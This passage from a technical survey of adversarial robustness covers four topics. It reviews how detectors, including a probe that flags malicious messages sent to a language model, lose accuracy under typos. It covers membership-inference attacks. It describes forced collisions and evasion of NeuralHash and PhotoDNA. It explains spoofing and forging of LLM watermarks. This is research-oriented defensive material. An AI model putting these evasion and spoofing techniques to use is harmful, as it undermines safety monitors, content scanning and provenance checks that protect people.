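These averages are far apart, so a detector might separate the groups well. But neither attack tried to keep the embedding stable. An attacker who knew about the detector could use EOT to include the six alterations in the search, which Sawai and Zhou did not test. The table therefore shows only that a detector could catch attackers who don't adapt to it. The attacks also allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, which may well be enough for an attack to succeed while keeping the embedding stable.

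The result is consistent with the January study, which tested whether a label stays the same. An embedding can move a lot without changing the label a classifier derives from it.

Some attacks still worked despite the alterations, even without being adapted to them. Sawai and Zhou compressed the attacked pictures before passing them to a captioning program. At the best setting for each attack, the share of captions that matched the attacker's target fell from 56% to 35% for GapAttack and from 48% to 31% for the simpler attack.

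An attacker can also defeat a detector just by pushing an image further into the wrong region. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that measured how far an input lay from its neighbours. It missed images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even though the attacker had ignored the detector.

Stronger random alterations would make the detector harder to fool, but they also distort legitimate uploads. In the EOT tests on ImageNet pictures, the network correctly labelled randomly altered pictures that no attacker had modified only 70% of the time. A detector that used such strong alterations would raise many false alarms.

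### Changes that training did not cover

EOT assumes that the attacker uses the same alterations as the defender. An attacker can also choose a kind of change that the classifier wasn't trained on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other norms.

Training a classifier against one kind of change can raise or lower its resistance to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training against striped patterns called Gabor noise also improved resistance to elastic distortion and to changes bounded by several norms. Training on ℓ1 changes, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, improved resistance to geometric and weather effects. Training on JPEG compression reduced resistance to other changes the most, and training on wood-grain patterns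 also reduced resistance to many of them. A developer who adds a new kind of change to the training data therefore needs to retest the classifier against the old ones.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with half-transparent grids of coloured polygons laid over ImageNet photographs. They trained a standard network for three more rounds with these masks on half of the pictures. One version was trained on a single pattern in one colour scheme, another on that pattern in two colour schemes, and a third on random patterns in both schemes.

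All three networks held up well against masks with new shapes. Five-sided and 20-sided polygon masks fooled them on fewer than 16% of the pictures they had previously labelled correctly, compared with 39% and 47% for the original network. Rotating the mask by 45 degrees and doubling its opacity also made little difference, although the rotated mask was a weak attack to begin with.

Colour was the exception. The version trained on one colour scheme did worse on the other, and all three did worse on a scheme that none had seen. The version trained on random patterns did best when shape and colour were both new, but its training had taught it to ignore only a certain range of masks.

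This limit is real and probably underestimated, because Zimmerli and colleagues used fixed masks, while an attacker could search for the shape and colours that work best against a particular network.

A classifier should ignore a mask only if people can still recognise the picture underneath. To check this, six people sorted masked pictures into ten clearly different classes, with 25 pictures at each opacity. The networks chose among the same ten classes. The version in the table was trained on masks with one pattern and one colour scheme, then tested on a new pattern in the same colours.

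| Opacity (out of 255) | People | Original network | Network trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% |

People could nearly always name the object even under the strongest mask, so the original network collapsed because it was too sensitive to the mask, not because the picture was unrecognisable. The paper concludes that people were more robust at every opacity, but its figures show the trained network doing slightly better than people at 64 and 96. Six people made only 150 judgements at each level, so differences of two points mean little. The gap at 128 is larger, but it may not hold for ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, many of which look alike.

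### How far augmentation restores a text defence

Text defences face the same problem when people make typing mistakes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and judges whether a user's message is malicious. When they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, it detected 97.4% of malicious ones.

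Ordinary variations in spelling, capitalisation and punctuation, about three characters per message, cut the probe's detection of malicious messages from 97.4% to 85.4%. Adjusting the alarm threshold could not restore the original performance. The variations rarely changed what the messages meant. In a separate check that also included much heavier typing errors, another language model judged that the meaning had come across unchanged in 94.6% of 594 pairs of replies.

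David and colleagues then retrained the probe on messages with random combinations of such variations. Detection of the altered messages rose to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss, and detection of unaltered messages did not fall. Combinations that the probe had not seen could explain some of the remaining loss, but detection still ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% when the test used one kind of variation at a time, all of which had appeared in training.

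Where the probe read the model's state mattered more than the training data. The original probe read it at the end of the user's message, where a nearby typo has the greatest effect. The researchers added a short fixed text after the message and trained a probe to read the state at the end of that text. This probe detected 99.3% of unaltered malicious messages and 98.7% of altered ones.

The losses in these tests show real limits of the original and retrained probes, because the tests did not search for the most damaging variation. An attacker who did would do at least as well.

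Changing the source of the messages reduced detection far more than typing mistakes did. David and colleagues repeatedly left one dataset out of training and tested the original type of probe on it. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the probe detected an average of only 38.9% of the malicious ones, even without added typos.

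## Experiments that infer training data from a model's tolerance

A classifier usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. The attacker already has a record, such as a photograph or a patient's measurements, and wants to know whether the developer trained the classifier on it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if all the training records come from cancer patients.

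A classifier's tolerance can reveal whether an example was in its training data, because training enforces tolerance only around the training examples. A network trained on many shifted copies of a photograph may keep the same label under almost any small shift of that photograph, but change its label more often when a photograph outside the training data is shifted. Adversarial training can create the same difference for changes chosen to cause errors.

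Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared the tolerance of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on training and test images. Under a PGD attack of 8/255, the network kept the correct label on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Suppose an attacker runs PGD on an image and guesses that it was in the training data if the network still labels it correctly. If half the images come from the training data, the attacker will be right about 75% of the time. Checking only whether the network labels the unaltered image correctly would make the attacker right about 56% of the time.

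### A test that needs only labels

PGD needs the network's gradients, but Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that an attacker who sees only labels can run a similar test. With random noise, it works like this:

1. Take a record and its correct label.
2. Make many slightly altered copies.
3. Submit each copy and count how many get the correct label.
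4. Train a *shadow model*, a stand-in for the target, on similar data. The attacker knows which records the shadow model learned from, so they can find the count that best separates those records from others.
5. Guess that the target trained on the record if its count reaches that threshold.

*TabPATE* (2026) uses a version that doesn't need the correct label. It compares each answer with the model's answer on the unaltered record:

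s(x) = (1/N) × the number of copies for which f(x + zᵢ) = f(x),

where N is the number of copies and zᵢ is the noise added to copy i.

Suppose an attacker submits 20 variations of each of two images, one from the training data and one not. The training image keeps its label in 19 variations, a score of 0.95, and the other keeps its label in 14, a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 17 out of 20, the attacker correctly guesses that only the first image was in the training data.

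The test can still mistake an unseen image for a training image. If an unseen image keeps its label under 70% of all possible variations, a random sample of 20 will reach the threshold about 11% of the time. Testing more variations would make this error less likely, but it wouldn't help with an unseen image that is easy to classify and keeps its label under almost every variation.

The size of the alterations also matters. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, rotations of one to eight degrees and shifts of one or two pixels revealed whether an image was in the training data. Smaller changes rarely affected the classifier's label for any image, while larger ones often changed it for training images and new images alike.

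Choquette-Choo and colleagues also estimated each image's margin by searching for the decision boundary using only the model's labels, and guessed that images with large margins were training images. The search took about 2,500 queries per image, which cost roughly 25 cents. The table compares the attacks on equal numbers of training records and new ones. The single-query attack guesses that any record the model mislabels is new.

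| Data | Single query | Confidence scores | Labels of altered copies | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | not tested |

Labels alone worked about as well as scores. Tolerance added 20 percentage points on the shopping records and nothing on the census records. It added at most 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, because the network was so much more accurate on its training images that a single query already revealed most of them.

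Hiding or distorting the scores therefore offers little protection. MemGuard, a defence that changes the scores but never the label, reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only attacks.

An attacker can also measure tolerance by counting the steps an attack needs to turn a record into an adversarial example. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* that this count reliably indicates whether the record was in the training data, with or without access to the model's internals.

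### What robust training adds

Song and colleagues tested six methods of robust training. Their attacks guess that an image is a training image if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. They measured that confidence on the unaltered image, after a PGD attack or, for networks with provable bounds, in the worst case that the bounds allow. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks for three kinds of training:

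| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with PGD | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | not tested |

Training with interval bounds leaked the most on faces and the least on clothing. The clothing network fitted its training data poorly, classifying 90% of training images correctly compared with 100% under ordinary training. It was therefore about as tolerant of changes to new images as to training images, which left little difference to reveal which images it had been trained on.

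Larger training budgets increased the leak. On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 66.5% of the time at a training budget of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Song and colleagues also removed individual images from the training data and retrained. This changed the robust network's confidence in the removed image more than it changed the ordinary network's, which supports their explanation that robust training gives each image more influence.

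### Why average accuracy misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously violates some people's privacy, while the second is practically useless.

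Real attacks can have the same problem. A simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign of membership was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low *false-positive rate*, the share of unseen records the attack wrongly flags, and reporting the *true-positive rate*, the share of training records it finds. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes this as how researchers now quantify privacy risk, and links it to the EU's legal test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

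The label-only attacks look much weaker by this measure. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all the training records, so an accuracy of 88% implies that they also flagged about 24% of the unseen ones. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data. The attack would flag those 100 and nearly 2,400 others, so about 96% of its positive results would be wrong. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten people.

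*Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false-positive rates. The paper's own attack did significantly better but requires the attacker to plant records in the training data.

Attackers who can see confidence scores can use a stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. It trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in that record. It checks which curve better matches the target model's confidence. An easy picture gets high confidence from both groups, so high confidence in it no longer counts as evidence of membership. LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

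In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to retest adversarial training. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's answers on the original and attacked images. AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training. The last two columns give the share of training images that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

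| Training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Found, CIFAR-10 | Found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 57.5% |

All four kinds of adversarial training leaked more than ordinary training, which confirms the main finding of Song and colleagues under a stricter test. But the PGD network leaked the most and was the least robust of the four, so a developer can't judge the leak from robust accuracy and has to measure it separately. AWP may leak less than PGD because it fits the training images less closely. It labelled 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, compared with 99% for PGD.

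### When augmentation hides records and when it exposes them

Augmentation usually makes a network fit the original images less closely, which should make it harder to tell that they were in the training data. But it also trains the network to keep its predictions steady under particular alterations, and an attacker who knows those alterations can test for that steadiness.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and shifted copies of them. With five-pixel shifts, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the score-based attack became less accurate. The attack that submitted shifted copies became more accurate than the score-based attack was against a network trained without shifts. They designed this setup to show the largest possible leak, since every round of training included every shift and the attacker used the same ones.

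Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, also warn that developers may underestimate the leak. Their attack, which uses all the altered copies of an image together, did better on some networks trained with augmentation than older attacks did on networks trained without it. But that comparison changes both the attack and the training. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) tested attacks that used altered copies on six datasets and found that networks trained with augmentation still leaked less overall.

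Li and colleagues found that submitting ten altered copies helped LiRA if the alterations matched those used in training but made it less successful if they didn't, so an attacker benefits from knowing which alterations were used. The results also depend on the kind of augmentation. Adding Gaussian noise to the usual crops and flips barely changed the share of CIFAR-10 training images found, from 8.2% to 8.3%. Deliberately giving some CIFAR-100 images wrong labels during training cut the share from 34.2% to 19.5%. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full certainty, reduced the leak on CIFAR-10 but increased it on CIFAR-100.

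Two papers from 2026 suggest that well-chosen augmentation can protect records considerably. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* reports that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true-positive rate was 19.6% without augmentation, and that augmentation cut it by a factor of up to 100. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues combined stronger augmentation with other measures against overfitting. At the same false-positive rate, LiRA then identified 2.7% of the CIFAR-10 training images, down from 10.3%. The share fell to 0.5% when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

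Jebreel and colleagues also made the attacker choose a threshold using only shadow models. When the model was trained with the stronger augmentation and training images made up 1% of those checked, about a third of the images that LiRA flagged were false alarms. Repeating the training produced quite different sets of flagged images. An attacker could still investigate the flagged records further, so Jebreel and colleagues don't conclude that the risk is gone.

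### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the gradient that each record contributes and adds random noise to the result before updating the parameters. Its strength is a *privacy budget*, which researchers also write as ε, although it has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation. Apart from a tiny extra term, the guarantee for every record is

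true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

With a privacy budget (ε) of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above about 0.27%. With a budget of 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the true-positive rate at that false-positive rate.

The measured protection from DP-SGD can be much better than its guarantee. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on an image generator trained on photographs of celebrities. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1% of the training images, the attacks found between 10.2% and 22.4% without DP-SGD and at most 1.8% with it, even at a privacy budget of 10.

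Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared DP-SGD with five defences that offer no privacy guarantee. They added so little noise in DP-SGD that its guarantee was meaningless, and the low noise kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88% or more. DP-SGD still protected the most exposed records better than any of the other five defences.

Even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over the whole dataset, so a model that always reveals whether one person's record was in the training data, but reveals nothing about anyone else's, would pass the usual test. To measure leaks for the most exposed records, researchers planted records that resembled them and adapted the attack to each defence. The leaks were about ten times as large as earlier tests had indicated.

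Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only DP-SGD and a very strong penalty on large weights consistently weakened their label-only attacks, but both made the networks much less accurate. Using DP-SGD on a network already trained on other data kept most of the protection with little loss of accuracy.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) examined defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like. It found that recent defences worked by making networks rely on features that small perturbations can easily disrupt. A developer may therefore have to give up some robustness to protect the training data from this attack.

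### Faking membership

Auditors also use membership tests, for instance to check whether a developer trained on copyrighted pictures. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* that someone can alter a picture the model never trained on so that these tests classify it as a training image. The method essentially runs PGD in reverse, changing the pixels to raise the model's confidence in the correct label.

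They mixed equal numbers of faked and real training images and set the membership test's threshold so that it made both kinds of error equally often. Random guessing would make each error rate 50%. With changes of at most 4/255, the error rates were 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100. The fakes evidently looked more like training images than the real ones did.

Gao and colleagues tested attacks that use scores, including LiRA. A test that counts how often the label stays the same after small input changes may be just as easy to fool, because high confidence often goes with a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found this pattern in most of their robust models.

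The fakes can be detectable because their gradients are usually smaller than those of real training images, even at the same confidence. This happens because raising the confidence moves a picture to where the loss hardly changes with the input. The tests became harder to fool when they gave less weight to signs of membership where the gradient is small. The main experiments assume that both the faker and the auditor can see inside the network.

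A developer could mislead an auditor without altering the picture being tested. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers replacing the training records most similar to the tested one with other similar records. This can make a membership test give the wrong answer, even though it doesn't change whether the tested record is in the training data.

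## Evidence from image matching and watermark detection in use

Image-matching systems and text-watermark detectors must tolerate small changes because people constantly resize pictures and edit text, whereas most classifiers need that tolerance as a defence against attack. Researchers have tested image matching on copies of programs that companies use or ship, and text watermarks on laboratory models. They did not attack a live service in any of these tests.

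### How a perceptual hash works

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel of a picture produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash is designed to give similar-looking pictures the same or similar codes. A company can compare the codes of uploaded pictures with a list of codes for banned pictures.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would search photos that users upload to iCloud for known child sexual abuse material, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a picture keeps the same hash after slight cropping, resizing or conversion to black and white.

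Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the program from a Mac. It works as follows:

1. Resize the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. Run it through a neural network that turns it into 128 numbers.
3. Multiply these by a fixed table of weights to get 96 new numbers.
4. Write 1 for each positive number and 0 for each negative one, which gives a hash of 96 bits.

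Each bit records which side of a flat boundary the picture's 128 numbers fall on. The 96 boundaries divide the space into cells, and all pictures in the same cell share a hash. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers to altered copies of a picture and different numbers to different pictures, so that copies would usually have the same hash as the original.

### Forced matches and missed copies

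Within weeks of the announcement, a developer rebuilt NeuralHash from code hidden in an earlier version of the iPhone's software. Another user then produced a collision, which is a pair of unrelated images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

Struppek and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can force one. As a stand-in for the banned list, they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs. They took 10,000 ImageNet pictures and gave each one the most similar hash on the list as its target. The attack then changed the picture to lower

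(1/96) × the sum over all bits of max(0, −sᵢyᵢ),

where yᵢ is the number behind bit i, and sᵢ is +1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Bits that already match add nothing, so the attack works only on the others. A further term penalised visible changes.

The attack succeeded on 90.8% of the pictures. On average, the most altered pixel in each picture changed by about 16% of the brightness range, roughly five times the usual limit of 8/255, and some pictures had visible patches of colour. Someone could send such pictures to an innocent person to get that person flagged, or use them to flood reviewers with false alarms.

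A forced collision involves both kinds of error. The attacker makes a fairly small change to a harmless picture and the system's answer changes, as in a sensitivity example. This works only because the banned picture's cell, which should contain only copies of that picture, also contains pictures of other things.

Hiding a banned picture is even easier. Struppek and colleagues changed at least one bit of the hash on every picture they tried, in about five steps on average. They could also flip more than half of the bits every time. Ordinary editing tools, which need no access to the program, also changed the hash:

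| Edit | Average share of bits changed |
|---|---|
| Mild JPEG compression | about 2% |
| Changed colour saturation | 1% to 2% |
| Rotation by one degree | more than 5% |
| Shift by 32 pixels across and down | about 11% |
| Mirror image | 29% |
| Doubled contrast | about 37% |

Two per cent of 96 bits is about two bits, so even a mildly compressed copy can fail to match exactly. Mirroring is a convenient way to disguise an image because the recipient can flip it back. Struppek and colleagues suspect that Apple trained the network mainly on colour changes, which would explain why it tolerates those better than rotation or mirroring.

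Similar pictures get similar hashes, so a hash also reveals something about its picture. Given only the hash, a small network classified the picture correctly among 85 categories 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing.

### False matches between ordinary photographs

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, looked for collisions between pictures that had not been altered to collide. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, including at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. They computed the hashes with a copy of NeuralHash from an iPhone and with leaked code for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, which more than 150 organisations use.

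PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, and even copies of the same picture rarely have identical hashes. A developer therefore sets a threshold, and two pictures match if the distance between their hashes is below it. Microsoft has not published its threshold, so the researchers tried two values from earlier work:

| Matching rule | False matches | Known duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | 64.7% |
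| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

Raising PhotoDNA's threshold makes it more tolerant, so it misses fewer duplicates but produces more false matches. A developer can reduce both errors by using a better hash, but not by adjusting the threshold. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA had lower rates of both errors than NeuralHash.

The share of missed duplicates may overstate how many copies a system that looks only for copies would miss. Some of the near-duplicates were separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which such a system doesn't need to match. Apple's design may also have accepted hashes that were close but not identical, which would have caught more copies but also produced more false matches.

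If NeuralHash's 96 bits were random and independent, the first false match would be expected after about 280 trillion pictures. It came after about 70,000, because face photographs tend to share many bits. Among the same number of pictures without people, neither program produced any false matches.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of 100 million face photographs, about 5.5% would share a NeuralHash with another. That figure comes from comparing every photograph with every other, whereas a matching system compares uploads only with a banned list. The 12 false matches amount to about one in 1.7 billion pairs, against about one in 20 billion for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150. The European Commission has cited a false-positive rate of at most one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, but the report behind that figure does not explain how its author calculated it, so it is hard to say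 how far the new result contradicts it.

Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and the researchers confirm that the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. But they could not test either program on real abuse material, and the celebrity portraits they used are unusually uniform.

### Apple's safeguards and the end of the plan

Apple did not intend to act on a single match. In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) described three further checks:

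- Its servers could not decrypt any matches until an account had about 30 of them.
- A second, independent perceptual hash would then check low-resolution versions of the matching pictures.
- Human reviewers would look at those versions before Apple disabled an account or reported anyone.

Apple had compared 100 million harmless photographs with the real list of banned hashes and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At that rate, if false matches are independent, an account would need nearly six million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

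False matches within one person's library may not be independent, since the library often contains many pictures of the same faces. The false-match rate also depends on the list's contents. With a hypothetical list of a million hashes of portraits like those in the celebrity set, a new portrait would have roughly a one in 1,700 chance of a false match, but Apple's three false matches come from the real list.

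The threshold gives little protection against an attacker who can make 30 colliding pictures, which is why Apple added the second hash. Apple kept that algorithm private so that an attacker could not compute gradients for it. The algorithm may not stay secret, since Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's algorithm either, but its code leaked and anyone can now run it.

After the first collision appeared, Apple said the extracted program was a generic version, not the one it would use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images. MacRumors reports that attackers would also have needed hashes from the banned list. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone with a collection of abuse material could compute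 hashes from it, and some would probably be on the list.

All three safeguards reduce false accusations but not missed copies. The threshold increases the effect of misses. If NeuralHash missed 65% of copies, an account would need about 85 banned pictures on average to reach 30 matches.

Apple paused the plan a month after announcing it and dropped it in December 2022, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). In a letter of August 2023, which Pitz published in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, Apple explained that it had concluded scanning was not practically possible without endangering users' security and privacy. It warned that governments might demand searches for other content and said that scanning systems on other platforms had flagged innocent parents. Apple did not mention collisions in the letter,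 so there is no direct evidence that the attacks ended the plan.

In July 2026, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit accusing Apple of failing to limit the spread of abuse material on iCloud. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), she found that no existing law requires companies to search for such material. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, but the company has not disclosed what it does there.

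### Watermarks that survive a change of meaning

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that shows which company's language model wrote a passage. A model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. In a common scheme called KGW, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new token. The model then favours green tokens. A reader can't see the pattern, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens and compute

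z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Ordinary text scores around 0, and the usual threshold for detection is 4.

Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, of which 150 are green, and γ is 0.5. Chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, so z is 50/7.07, or about 7.1. An attacker then replaces two tokens to reverse the meaning. If each list depends only on the token before it, each replacement can affect the colour of two tokens, so at most four green tokens are lost and z is still at least 6.5. A single "not" may be enough to make a true statement false, and in this example the attacker could replace any ten tokens without z falling below the threshold.

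Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this piggyback spoofing. They define a watermark as robust if, for every edit up to size ε, the detector misses the edited text with a probability below δ. Like a certified radius, this guarantee covers every change up to a given size, including those that reverse the meaning. A text with its meaning reversed is an invariance example if the detector is meant to show that the company's model made the statement, but the detector is still right if it is only meant to show that the model wrote most of the words.

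Researchers tested three watermarks on two language models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, with 500 prompts. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 to make each passage inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words. With the KGW watermark on Llama 2, 94.17% of the edited passages still had a watermark detection score above 4. The researchers read 100 of the edited passages and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. They put the overall success rate above 90%, but if the two results are independent, only about 87% of edits would both score above 4 and meet the researchers' criteria.

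Another experiment inserted offensive tokens at random places. The detector still recognised the median passage after additions of more than 20% of its length, or about 40 tokens in a 200-token passage. An OpenAI moderation program rated these passages as violating its rules with a median confidence above 0.8, compared with an average of about 0.01 before the change. An attacker could insert more tokens when the watermark was more robust.

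### Forging a watermark from scratch

Piggyback spoofing requires text written by the watermarked model. If the provider lets the public use its detector, an attacker can instead generate text with another model, choosing a token at each step that raises the detector's score. The detector's tolerance also helps the attacker here, because only the total score has to pass the threshold. Against KGW, this attack succeeded 98% of the time with about three queries per token.

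Pang, Hu and colleagues propose adding noise to the detector's score. They compute the noise from the text and a secret key, so repeating a query gives the same result and the attacker can't average the noise away. The noise cut the same attack's success rate to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. An attacker who changed several tokens between queries might still learn something, but would need many more queries.

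Forgers can also imitate a watermark without using the detector. Earlier methods collected millions of watermarked tokens to work out the pattern. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model on only 100 pairs of a human text and its watermarked paraphrase. The attack performed strongly across six watermarking schemes. Because it doesn't rely on editing a genuine text, a fix for piggyback spoofing would not necessarily stop it.

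### Proposed remedies

A provider could avoid tolerating too many changes by attaching a digital signature to each text. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, but changing one character of the text invalidates it, so anyone can remove the proof of origin.

Other proposals try to make the watermark depend on meaning, so that it survives paraphrasing but not a reversal of meaning. Early versions relied on general-purpose sentence embeddings. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) explains that these embeddings often barely change when a small edit reverses the meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found the same problem with the embeddings of "good" and "bad". *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) therefore trains a separate model to respond to changes in meaning and sentiment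 but not to rewording. Its protection depends on how well that model recognises a change of meaning, which an attacker can test with unusual wording.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) argues that a single signal can't both survive editing and reveal it. Its scheme, Cocktail, mixes a robust signal and a fragile one into every token, much as some image watermarks combine the two kinds of mark. If both are intact, the text is probably as the model wrote it. If only the robust one remains, the text came from the model but someone has changed it. A broken fragile mark is a reason not to hold the provider responsible for the exact words, though it doesn't show whether the editor corrected a typo or reversed a claim.

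### What real attackers do

Attackers outside the laboratory may not bother with optimised perturbations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and universities, could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding for network intrusion detection, and describes the most practical attacks there as simple changes made without any knowledge of the model or any queries to it.

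Lists of real incidents need careful reading too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to do so. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker would want.

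This evidence is limited because a company that finds a disguised file usually can't tell how the attacker made it, and may never notice successful attacks. Intrusion detectors are also hard to study from outside, since attackers rarely see their code or outputs. Apple's plan, by contrast, would have put NeuralHash on every user's device, where anyone with some technical skill could compute its gradients.

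The finding also has little bearing on attacks that don't need gradients. Mirroring a picture can hide it from NeuralHash, and piggyback spoofing takes one query to the model and a change of a few words. Attackers may also be able to replace gradients with trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. This would probably take more attempts, because gradients show which positions matter most.

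## What robustness tests miss and how to correct them

Robust accuracy is an average over a fixed set of test images, but an attacker can choose the inputs on which a classifier is weakest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes a way to look for such inputs. The idea comes from tests of differential privacy, in which auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check what the model reveals about them.

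The canaries in this audit are CIFAR-10 photographs with a wrong label:

1. Train the defended model on the normal data. For each training image, find the wrong label with the highest score, called the runner-up.
2. Estimate how easily an attack could make the runner-up win. If m is the true label's lead over the runner-up, the estimate is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where ‖∇m‖₁ adds up how strongly each pixel value affects the lead.
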